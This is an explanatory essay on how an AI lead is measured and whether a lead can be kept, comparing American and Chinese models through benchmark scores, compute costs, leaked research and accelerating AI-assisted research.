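# Why a lead in AI is hard to keep, and what that means for setting norms

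## What an AI lead is and how it is measured

A lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is the gap in capability between the best models of the leading company or country and those of the next one, for which the same gap is a lag. Governments and firms spend heavily to widen or close it, and some large decisions now depend on its size. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as US companies' lead over China allows. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Qian thinks they confuse the gap between models with other parts of the "AI race". The usual measures can also give different results, even for the gap between models that anyone can test.

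### Models, weights and compute

Most of the models are large language models, which write text and code and can carry out long tasks on a computer. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever holds them can run the model and alter it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, though its training data and code may stay private. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and outsiders can use the model only through the developer's service, if at all.

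The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, has to test open-weight and closed models differently. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), its staff downloaded the weights of the Chinese models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on servers they controlled. They queried the OpenAI and Anthropic models through an online service. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) says that open weights are attractive because users can adapt a model to their needs, but that users can also strip out its guardrails. A developer can change or switch off a closed model, but cannot do this to copies of an open-weight model that others have already downloaded.

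Training compute is the number of arithmetic steps used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-5, a figure it labels speculative, and 9.7 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek V4 Pro, roughly a seventh as much. More compute tends to produce a better model, but how much better depends on compute efficiency, which is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of money or compute. Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, is also speculative and is more than seven times the GPT-5 figure, yet Grok 4 scored slightly lower than GPT-5, which came out a month later.

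The frontier is the set of most capable AI models at a given time, and the public frontier includes only those that have been released. As of late 2026, American companies hold the public frontier, led by Anthropic (Claude) and OpenAI (GPT), with Google, Meta and SpaceXAI close behind. China's main developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen), and France has Mistral. The leading American models are closed, while many of the Chinese ones are open-weight, though Alibaba has kept some of its largest closed. The order changes quickly. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July, on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and ninth by mid-September. By late November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat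 as models may fall behind*, Claude Fable 5.2 led the same index with 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, though part of that gap came from a change in the index's method.

### Four kinds of lead

A lead in released models is the easiest to observe, because outsiders can run the tests themselves. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score, GPT-4 stayed on top for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest run, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI data through mid-2026.

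A lead in unreleased models is much harder to see. Developers have a model before they sell it, and they withhold some models altogether, so a company could be well ahead of its rivals even if its released models are only as good as theirs. Epoch AI warns that its estimate of the gap may be too small because the leading closed developers do not always release their best models, for reasons of safety, commerce or competition.

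A lead in chips is a lead in the hardware used to make and run models. US-led restrictions keep China from buying some of the most advanced processors and the machines that make them. Chinese developers have still been catching up rapidly, as The Korea Times notes. The chip gap and the model gap are clearly connected, but one is a poor measure of the other.

A lead can also be in adoption, which is how far an economy, a government or an armed force has put AI to use. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has written that "innovation laggards can be diffusion leaders", where diffusion means the spread of a technology beyond its first developers. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) reports that middle powers hope to lead in this way, since few of them can expect to build the strongest models. IAI's *What Does It Take to Be an AI Leader?* counts adoption as one of five separate factors, alongside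 economic power, innovation, regulation and diplomacy.

A country can be ahead on any of these measures without other states following it. Fang and Zhang (2025), in *Reconceptualizing Technological Leadership*, distinguish "leading", which is being ahead, from "leadership", which is getting other states to accept one's rules and standards. They give the example of Usain Bolt, who outran every other sprinter for a decade without any of them regarding him as their leader. Other states can also buy or copy a country's technology without following it. The distinction matters for norms, the shared expectations about what states and firms should do, because a country might have the best models while nobody adopts its rules for them.

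### Two ways of stating a gap

Nearly all published measurements concern released models, and they express the lead as either a score difference or a time lag. The score difference is the leader's best score on a given date minus the follower's. The time lag is the number of months since the leader first reached the follower's present score. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* gives an example of a time lag. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and on 20 January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 passed several of the same marks on a range of tests, so the lag on those marks was 4.3 months.

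The scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a tester can mark. Plain percentages on benchmarks are a bad way to compare models because the gap depends on the test. When CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the two scored 97% and 100% on one set of competition mathematics problems, a gap of 3 points. On PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%, a gap of 34 points. A benchmark on which both models score nearly 100% cannot show much of a difference between them, however large the difference is. Percentages that compare countries can have the same problem. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) gives a gap of 3%, which stands for scores of 83.4 and 81.1 on a single benchmark.

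### The item response model

To get round this, CAISI borrows a method from educational testing, item response theory, which puts the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions on one scale. Here the models are the students. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the probability p that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

When ability equals difficulty, p is one half. The formula is easier to read in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, which equal e^(θ − δ). If two models attempt the same task, dividing one model's odds by the other's cancels δ and leaves e raised to the difference in their abilities. A given gap in ability therefore multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task, easy or hard, which gives a score difference on this scale a definite meaning.

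CAISI fitted the model to the results of 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks and scaled the scores so that every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. In May 2026 it published scores of 1260 for GPT-5.5 and 800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5 (3 to the power 460/200). If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's odds are 12.5 to 1, or about a 93% chance. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points either way, so the range is roughly 91% to 94% if the two errors are independent.

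The same factor produces a different gap at other success rates. On tasks where DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeds 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 58% of the time, a gap of 48 points. The gap shrinks to 9 points on tasks where DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeds 90% of the time, because GPT-5.5 should reach 99%.

The model simplifies by giving each AI system a single ability for all tasks. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 79% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 46%, an odds ratio of about 4.4. On FrontierScience, a set of science problems, they scored 79% and 74%, a ratio of only 1.3. Both ratios are far below 12.5. Averaging over tasks of mixed difficulty lowers such ratios, so some shortfall is expected, but the difference between the two tests suggests that DeepSeek V4 Pro is closer to the frontier in some subjects than in others. The overall figure therefore depends on which subjects the tester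 picks and how much each one counts. CAISI weighted five fields equally in May. When it evaluated GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, it fitted a separate scale for cyber skills. It found GLM-5.2 level with a US model from December 2025 overall, but with one from February 2026 on cyber tasks.

Epoch's index uses a similar formula, which the paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds a slope for each benchmark because some tests separate models more sharply than others. A gap of 8 ECI points multiplies the odds by about 5 on ARC-AGI, an earlier set of puzzles, and by about 2 on WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks. Epoch fixes the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Points on Epoch's scale and CAISI's are not comparable, which is one reason to measure the gap in months as well, since a month is the same length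 on any index.

### Why the score gap and the time lag can part

The lag is roughly the score gap divided by how fast the frontier has been rising. Epoch AI finds that the frontier gained 6 ECI points a year before the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024, and 14 points a year since. Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before they answer. A gap of 8 points is a lag of 16 months at the older pace and about 7 months at the newer one.

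Nor do the two measures have to move together. Epoch's scores for three open-weight models, each the best of its kind on the day it came out, show them moving in opposite directions twice within fourteen months:

| Open-weight model | Released | Its score | Best score of any model that day | Score gap | Time since a closed model first reached its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B | November 2023 | 117.0 | 126.2 | 9.2 | 7.6 months |
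| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 122.6 | 127.6 | 5.0 | 13.1 months |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | 142.7 | 9.6 | 3.5 months |

The frontier hardly moved between the first two rows. Open models got closer to GPT-4's score, but their lag in time grew because GPT-4 was getting older and they still hadn't matched it. Then reasoning models arrived and the frontier jumped. DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly 10 points behind, but its lag in time was short, since OpenAI had passed its score only that September. The individual scores are uncertain by several points, so the decimals mean little, but the pattern is large enough to hold despite that uncertainty.

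The measured lag also depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models in early 2026 at four months, counting a follower as caught up with an older model unless the older one was significantly better. When it required the follower to score strictly higher, the same data gave a lag of six months.

The best measure depends on the use. If one side's AI is attacking a computer network and the other side's is defending it, the most relevant measure is probably the score gap on that day. For a government preparing for a dangerous capability, the lag in months is more useful because it indicates the preparation window, the time between the capability's first appearance and its wide availability. But a measured lag is the age of the frontier that followers have now matched. The government needs to know when they will match today's frontier, which nobody can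 observe yet.

Those who expect leads to be short usually give three reasons. Fast improvement makes any given level of capability cheaper to reach, so followers can soon afford to build what only the leader could before. Open release lets anyone download the weights of strong models and run, study or build on them. The number of capable developers is also growing, as CAISI observed of China in November 2025, so any leader has more rivals who might catch up.

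## The case that leads in AI wear away

The first argument that leads in AI wear away is that costs fall, so a capability only one company can afford today will soon be within reach of several, and of many a few years later. People who hold this view claim that no single capability stays exclusive for long, though they can accept that some company is always ahead. Some go further and expect the gap between the leader and the rest to close.

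### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, break the link between money and performance into two steps. A developer spends i dollars on compute, and the price of hardware determines how many operations b the money buys. The developer's algorithms then determine what performance p comes out of those operations:

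b = h(i) and p = a(b), so p = a(h(i)).

Both steps improve with time. AI chips have doubled in operations per dollar about every two years, and better algorithms get more out of each operation. On a graph of performance against spending, the curve slopes upward, and each improvement shifts it up and to the left. The new curve reaches any given level of performance at a lower cost, which is the access effect. It also gives more performance for any given budget, which is the performance effect. Because a single shift produces both effects, the progress that helps followers reach a given level also improves what the leader can do.

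The access effect can be very large. The cost of training a program to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed the same performance for a tenth of the price.

Pilz and colleagues then imagine three developers: a company that spends heavily to push the frontier, a second company with a moderate budget, and an individual. None of them can yet build a model with a given capability, "Capability X". As efficiency rises, the big spender gets there first, then the second company, then the individual. But by the time the individual has Capability X, the big spender has something considerably better. In this scenario, the leader loses its monopoly on each capability but not its lead.

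The lead itself shrinks only if something slows the leader, which in this model is a performance ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and after that bigger budgets barely improved them. Near a ceiling, the performance effect fades while the access effect continues, so followers narrow the gap.

### How fast the cost falls

Suppose that efficiency triples every year and that a capability costs $100 million to reach today. After t years, reaching it costs $100 million divided by 3ᵗ. The cost falls to $10 million after about 2.1 years and to $1 million after about 4.2 years.

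Tripling is close to what researchers estimated until recently. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, which means it falls by a factor of 2.8 a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price users pay to run a model that reaches a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, or about 3 after removing the effects of competition and cheaper chips.

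Newer estimates are much further apart. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho guesses a gain of 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. Ho's figure includes post-training, in which developers refine a model that has already learned from a large body of text. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fitted a trend line at each level of capability and got a weighted average of 60× and a median of 16×. Its author expects about 20× for the coming year. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author trained small models using the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, and found a gain of only 1.57× a year.

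| Source of the rate | Efficiency gain per year | Time for $100 million to fall to $10 million | Time to fall to $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | 1.57 times | 5.1 years | 10.2 years |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 1.0 year | 2.0 years |
| MIRI | 20 times | 0.8 years | 1.5 years |

The rows don't measure quite the same thing. Patel's experiment stopped at 10¹⁹ FLOP, a tiny fraction of what a modern model uses, and left out post-training, so its estimate is probably too low for the frontier. The high estimates rest on a handful of models at each capability level, and Ho points out that the same method has occasionally given absurd answers such as 30,000 times a year. Cheaper chips would shorten the times in every row. If operations per dollar also grow by a factor of 1.4 a year, the 2.1 years in the second row falls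 to 1.6. A government planning around these figures should probably allow for the first tenfold drop taking anywhere from under a year to several years.

### Diminishing returns and convergence

Cheaper compute alone doesn't close the gap, but diminishing returns might. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that developers on small budgets will end up with models nearly as good as the best. They measure performance by loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. Their formula, which comes from earlier work on how models improve with size, gives the loss L for training compute C:

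L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7.

The 1.7 is the part that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. Ten times the compute cuts the other part by about 30%. The first such cut is a big improvement, but each later one removes 30% of a smaller remainder, so after many of them another cut makes little difference.

In the next step of the argument, two developers start with $1,000 each. The "meek" one never spends more than that, while the other multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. Cheaper chips multiply both developers' effective compute by 1.4 a year, and better algorithms multiply it by another 2.8. As a result, even the meek developer's effective compute grows 3.9 times a year, while the big spender's grows 14 times.

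With these values, the gap in loss widens for about 3.3 years and peaks at 0.20, when the big spender is spending about 70 times as much as its rival. After ten years it is spending more than 300,000 times as much, but the gap has fallen to 0.09. After twenty years the gap is about 0.01. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson conclude that having more capital may not be enough for any company or country to keep a large advantage in the long run.

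They call their evidence from real models inconclusive. Among models priced between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens (word fragments), the best were rapidly catching up with the best at any price. When they compared models by size instead, the gap seemed to stay constant or even grow. They also doubt that the formula covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error and can go beyond imitating human text. Much of the recent progress at the frontier has come from this kind of training.

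A small gap in loss might still mean a large gap in usefulness. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether the gap in performance closes depends on how performance is scored. If the score has an upper limit, as a percentage does, both developers approach that limit and the gap eventually vanishes, however much faster the leader's compute grows. If the score has no limit, the gap closes only when the score rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow.

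Whether a lead shrinks or grows can depend on how it is measured. Suppose the leader's model fails at 1 step in 1,000 and the follower's at 2 in 1,000. On a ten-step job they succeed 99% and 98% of the time, a difference most users wouldn't notice. But the longest job each can finish half the time is about 693 steps for the leader and 346 for the follower. If both models become ten times more reliable, their success rates on the ten-step job rise to 99.9% and 99.8%, and the longest jobs rise to about 6,930 and 3,470 steps. The leader's advantage is then a tenth as large in success rate and ten times as large in job length.

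So convergence is a good prediction for tasks that a model can finish completely. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of chess. Engines keep improving, but a cheap phone can already beat any human, so the best engine offers no advantage to someone who only wants to beat humans. Where handling longer or harder tasks, or working faster, is always worth more, their mathematics gives no reason to expect the lead to disappear. Even where the gap eventually closes, it widens first and may take a long time to close.

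### The objection from scale

All of this assumes that better algorithms help everyone equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found it mostly wrong. The finding is notable because the lead author also wrote *Meek Models*.

Earlier work had estimated the total efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000 times. To find out where it came from, the researchers removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Together, the changes they tested accounted for a gain of less than 10 times. Other changes, which they could only estimate from published work, multiplied that by less than 10, so the total gain for a small developer was under 100 times.

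They then compared two designs at a range of sizes. One was the LSTM, an older kind of network, and the other was the Transformer, which appeared in 2017 and underlies today's language models. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Its advantage grew with scale, and extending the trend to the large models of 2023 gives an advantage of 352 times for early Transformers. Developers later corrected how they divide compute between a bigger model and more training text, which gave a further gain of 3.7 times. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the gain that the researchers could reconstruct.

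On the graph, the curve of performance against spending tilts rather than shifting evenly to the left, and it rises most at the right-hand end, where the big spenders are. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the period may have been only about 20 times, less than the gain from cheaper hardware.

The finding rests on a very long extrapolation. Ho notes that the experiments ran at 10¹⁸ FLOP and below, while the conclusions reach up to 10²³. The experiments also leave out better training data and post-training, which may be where most recent progress has come from. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests another explanation, which is that developers may have looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected to have more compute. If so, they might have found more small-scale gains if they had looked for them.

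There is also direct evidence of large efficiency gains below the frontier. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed and fairly low score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell 50-fold. The study also attributes 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. It therefore supports the access effect for old capabilities, but suggests that leading on a small budget would be hard.

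Fogelson and colleagues reply that a tilting curve has the same effect on convergence as faster growth in the leader's compute. Their result holds for any difference in growth rates, so the gap on a score with an upper limit still closes, but later.

The objection is serious for a hobbyist with $1,000, but much less so for the rivals that worry governments. Those rivals have perhaps a tenth of the leader's compute, which puts them well inside the range where Transformers have an advantage. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of about 4.1 times a year in the compute used to train notable models. If extra compute were the only source of progress, a follower that always had a tenth of the leader's compute would trail by about 20 months, the time compute takes to grow tenfold at that rate. If efficiency also tripled every year for everyone, the lag would fall to about 11 months. Yet Epoch AI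 finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. Either efficiency is more than tripling each year, or the followers are getting something from the leaders besides cheaper compute.

### Why ideas leak

One thing they get is published research. The main preprint server received about 12,500 AI papers in 2021 and nearly 45,000 in 2025. Companies also publish their models' architecture, or how the parts of the network fit together, and rivals build on it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses an updated version of LatentMoE, a design that the American chip company Nvidia proposed in January 2026, according to LeMagIT's *Kimi K3*. On 27 July, Moonshot in turn published the model's weights, a detailed technical report and three of its training tools (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*).

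Employees who move between companies take unpublished knowledge with them. *High stakes for nations in the great AI race* describes American companies hiring key people from each other because they might know the "secret sauce" behind a rival's model. Knowledge spreads this way slowly and at high cost. The article suggests that it spreads faster in China, where developers publish more and also poach each other's employees.

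The hardest thing to keep secret is that an idea works. Before a breakthrough, a research manager must decide whether to spend a year on an idea that may fail. Afterward, the manager knows the idea can work, and sometimes roughly how. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho calls this a "four minute mile" effect. Ho's examples include AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

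Leading companies have tried to stop their methods from leaking. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. Secrecy does seem to help, since Mertens and colleagues trace 14 to 18% of the differences between models to the company that made them. For the erosion view to be wrong, a company only has to keep enough of its secrets until it finds new ones.

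Ho is skeptical that leaks alone could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. The leader can also learn from followers by reading their papers and hiring their staff. Ho thinks distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) helps followers more than copied ideas do, though probably not enough to make up for the whole shortage.

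### Three episodes of catching up

**GPT-4.** GPT-4 led for a year from March 2023, with open-weight developers far behind. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) reran four tests from that period and scaled the scores so that the best result was 100. Meta's Llama 2, from mid-2023, scored 39.9, about half the score of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker OpenAI model than GPT-4. By December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4's release, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had reached 94.1, against 95.5 for GPT-4o, a cheaper and faster version of GPT-4. Other developers were able to catch up partly because OpenAI spent much of that time making GPT-4's abilities cheaper rather than adding much to them.

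DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI released o1-preview. Every major developer was already publishing research on giving models more time to reason when o1-preview appeared. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and o1 about ten times as much, though its figure for o1 is speculative. R1 matched o1-preview on some tests. On the set of tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, however, it was 12 points behind o1, and a revised version didn't close that gap until May 2025. They also say that hardly anyone used R1 for economically valuable work.

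**Kimi K3.** In May 2026 Amodei said that China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, on 16 July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivaled the best American models on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Those benchmarks did not test cyber attacks. Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*.

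Kimi K3 fell from third place in July to ninth by mid-September because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models, The Korea Times reports. It had also caught up unevenly. It took first place in a ranking of website code, where people vote for the result they prefer, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. On the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics questions, it solved about 39%, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90%.

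Cloutier and colleagues see a cycle in these episodes, in which a leading company finds something new and jumps ahead, the others work out what it did, and the gap closes until the next jump. They find that open-weight models have taken about half as long to catch up in each round as in the one before. But that trend comes from only three rounds, and they picked the tests partly by taste. They also still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their own work, even though Kimi K3 scores higher on their tests. The episodes are good evidence that others soon match any given model, but weaker evidence that the gap is closing for good, because each time the leaders had already moved further ahead or soon did.

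### Why a military lead cannot be stockpiled

Captain Kyle Dotterrer of the Army Cyber Institute applies the argument to war in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point. Dotterrer calls the leaking of ideas "idea fluidity" and concludes that the United States can't treat its AI advantage as a stockpile of breakthroughs that adversaries will need years to reproduce.

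The article contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. The physics of fission has been in textbooks for generations, yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons, because states can deny each other enriched uranium and precision machinery. AI also needs physical inputs, mainly chips and electricity, but companies sell them all over the world and supply is growing. AI developers also share their methods in far more detail, releasing technical reports and whole models as well as general principles.

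Dotterrer's examples are mostly civilian. In March 2023 someone leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA model, and within weeks hobbyists and researchers had produced versions that followed instructions, ran on smaller machines or handled images. In an internal memo that also leaked, a Google engineer wrote, "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI." Dotterrer points to R1 as the same process on a national scale, with a Chinese company recombining Western techniques while short of compute.

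If that is right, by the time an army has spent a year testing and installing a new model, its opponents may already have something similar. Dotterrer thinks the advantage goes to whoever has the computing power, engineers and organization to put each new model to use first, and lasts only as long as they keep doing so.

The comparison with uranium is the most doubtful part. Advanced chips come from a few suppliers, and the United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. Dotterrer considers such controls porous and politically short-lived, and notes that the US government allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in December 2025. Fogelson and colleagues would expect even tight controls only to delay a rival, at least for abilities with a natural limit. The delay could still be long enough to matter.

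The claim covers only the general-purpose models that armed forces build on, not finished military systems. Dotterrer says that fitting a model to a particular military problem depends on experience inside an organization, which doesn't spread through papers. A country could therefore lose its lead in models but keep its lead in military systems, or the other way around.

War also differs from most uses of AI because the result depends on an opponent. Pilz and colleagues observe that when one side's gain is the other's loss, a small edge in performance can bring a very large reward. Fogelson and colleagues make a similar point about cyber attacks, where there may be no useful upper limit on the number of targets, the speed of the attack or the ability to adapt to a defender. Two forces whose models have almost the same benchmark scores could still get very different results when they fight.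 A lead of a few months might decide an engagement, even if the side that holds it can't keep it until the next one.

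## The case that a lead can be kept or widened

In September 2026, after a summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China in AI "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump didn't say how he measured the lead, and his figure is well above the average gap of seven months that Epoch AI finds between the two countries' public models. A lead that long is still possible, because American companies may have more compute than their rivals can match, their AI may be speeding up their own research, and outsiders may not have tested their best models.

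### More compute buys a better model

Amodei made the argument from compute in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1. He guesses that the cost of any given capability falls about fourfold a year but, like Pilz and colleagues, thinks the leader can still stay ahead. In his illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. He argues that a smarter model is worth so much to companies that they spend whatever efficiency saves them on training one, so the company with the most chips stays ahead.

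Amodei thinks DeepSeek's models fit this pattern. Costs normally fall by a factor of three to four each year, and DeepSeek-V3 was worse than the best American models by the equivalent of a factor of two in compute, so the trend implies it should have cost about an eighth as much as American models developed a year earlier. Amodei also cites reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion, and guesses that the major American companies had only two to three times as many. Companies use many of their chips to develop the ideas behind a model, so the price of one training run understates the cost of competing.

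Amodei expected AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and thought that building it would take millions of chips. Several American companies would have that many, while China would have them only if export controls failed. If the controls held, only the United States and its allies would have such models, at least for a time.

Amodei's figures allow a rough estimate of how long. If a follower's costs fall by a factor of g each year and the leader has R times as much compute, the follower trails by t years, where

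R = gᵗ.

If a model needs a million chips and the whole fourfold annual fall in cost comes from using fewer chips, then a year later the same model needs 250,000. A follower stuck at 50,000 chips could build it after about 2.2 years, far longer than any lag Epoch AI has measured between American and Chinese models. A rival with a half or a third of the leader's chips would be only 6 to 10 months behind, which is close to Amodei's estimate that DeepSeek-V3 matched American models 7 to 10 months older.

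If compute were the only source of the lead, then by the same formula Trump's figures would require 4 times the rival's compute for a one-year lead and 8 times for an 18-month lead. If the rival also doubles its budget every year, those multiples rise to 8 and about 23. A fixed advantage in chips therefore gives a shorter lead when followers are growing quickly, and a country that wants a longer lead has to widen its advantage in chips first.

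Many American policy analysts reason in the same way. In *Sharper* (2026), a collection of work from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Janet Egan and Michelle Nie argue that limits on both chips and chipmaking equipment are vital to "maintain and extend" the lead. Amodei still holds this view too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he backs chip limits to keep China from taking the lead during the slowdown he proposes, as The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

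An obvious objection is that returns will diminish, and Amodei's own example shows how they might. If each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points, a $10 billion model solves every task on the list and has reached a ceiling. Amodei clearly thinks there will be harder tasks that people will pay for, and suggests that another factor of ten may separate an undergraduate's skill from a PhD's. Fogelson and colleagues' mathematics is consistent with this, but it doesn't show which tasks will have a ceiling.

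Another of the essay's claims has held up less well. Amodei thought several companies could build good reasoning models in early 2025 only because that kind of training was new, so spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains. He expected this to "rapidly cease to be true" as companies scaled up their spending to hundreds of millions of dollars. Yet Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models eighteen months later. Distillation or imported chips may account for part of that, in which case tighter controls could still lengthen the lag. American models have since pulled further ahead, but the period in which several companies could keep up has already lasted longer than Amodei expected.

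A jump in compute is also hard to repeat. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests that the leap in ability of Anthropic's Mythos model might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute, which the company may not be able to sustain.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Even a two-year lead would eventually run out if the follower kept improving at the same pace. Amodei replies that AI can help build smarter AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement (RSI), so the leader might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

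Suppose a follower is four months behind when the leader's research starts to run five times faster. In the next four months, the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in 20. If the follower then gets the same speed-up, it still reaches each point four months after the leader, but the gap between their models is now 20 months of progress at the old pace. If the follower never speeds up, the gap keeps growing.

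The table starts from a four-month lag and shows, for several speeds, the distance between the models in months of progress at the old pace.

| Leader's speed | Distance if the follower speeds up four months later | Distance after a year if the follower never speeds up | Calendar lag after that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 5.6 months | 8.8 months | 6.3 months |
| 2 times | 8 months | 16 months | 8 months |
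| 3 times | 12 months | 28 months | 9.3 months |
| 5 times | 20 months | 52 months | 10.4 months |

A government that tracked only the lag in months could miss most of the change in the lead. From the top row to the bottom one, the distance after a year grows almost sixfold, while the lag less than doubles. The lag can't exceed 12 months at that point, whatever the speed, because the follower has already passed the point where the leader began the year.

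The effect is larger if the speed-up keeps growing. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, imagines a company that makes two years of progress in one year, the next two years' worth in six months, and the next in three. After those 21 months, a follower four months behind by the calendar would be behind by as much progress as used to take 28 months. Nobody has observed repeated doublings like these, though there is now some evidence for the first step.

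### The evidence from Anthropic

That evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks. Its researchers worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to internal test results, training data and staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, so a lead could widen even if the leader's advantage in chips did not.

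Most of the evidence that outsiders can see is a trend in test scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The trend steepened around the time Claude became able to write code for hours on its own. Rodriguez adds that by August Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish, under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year.

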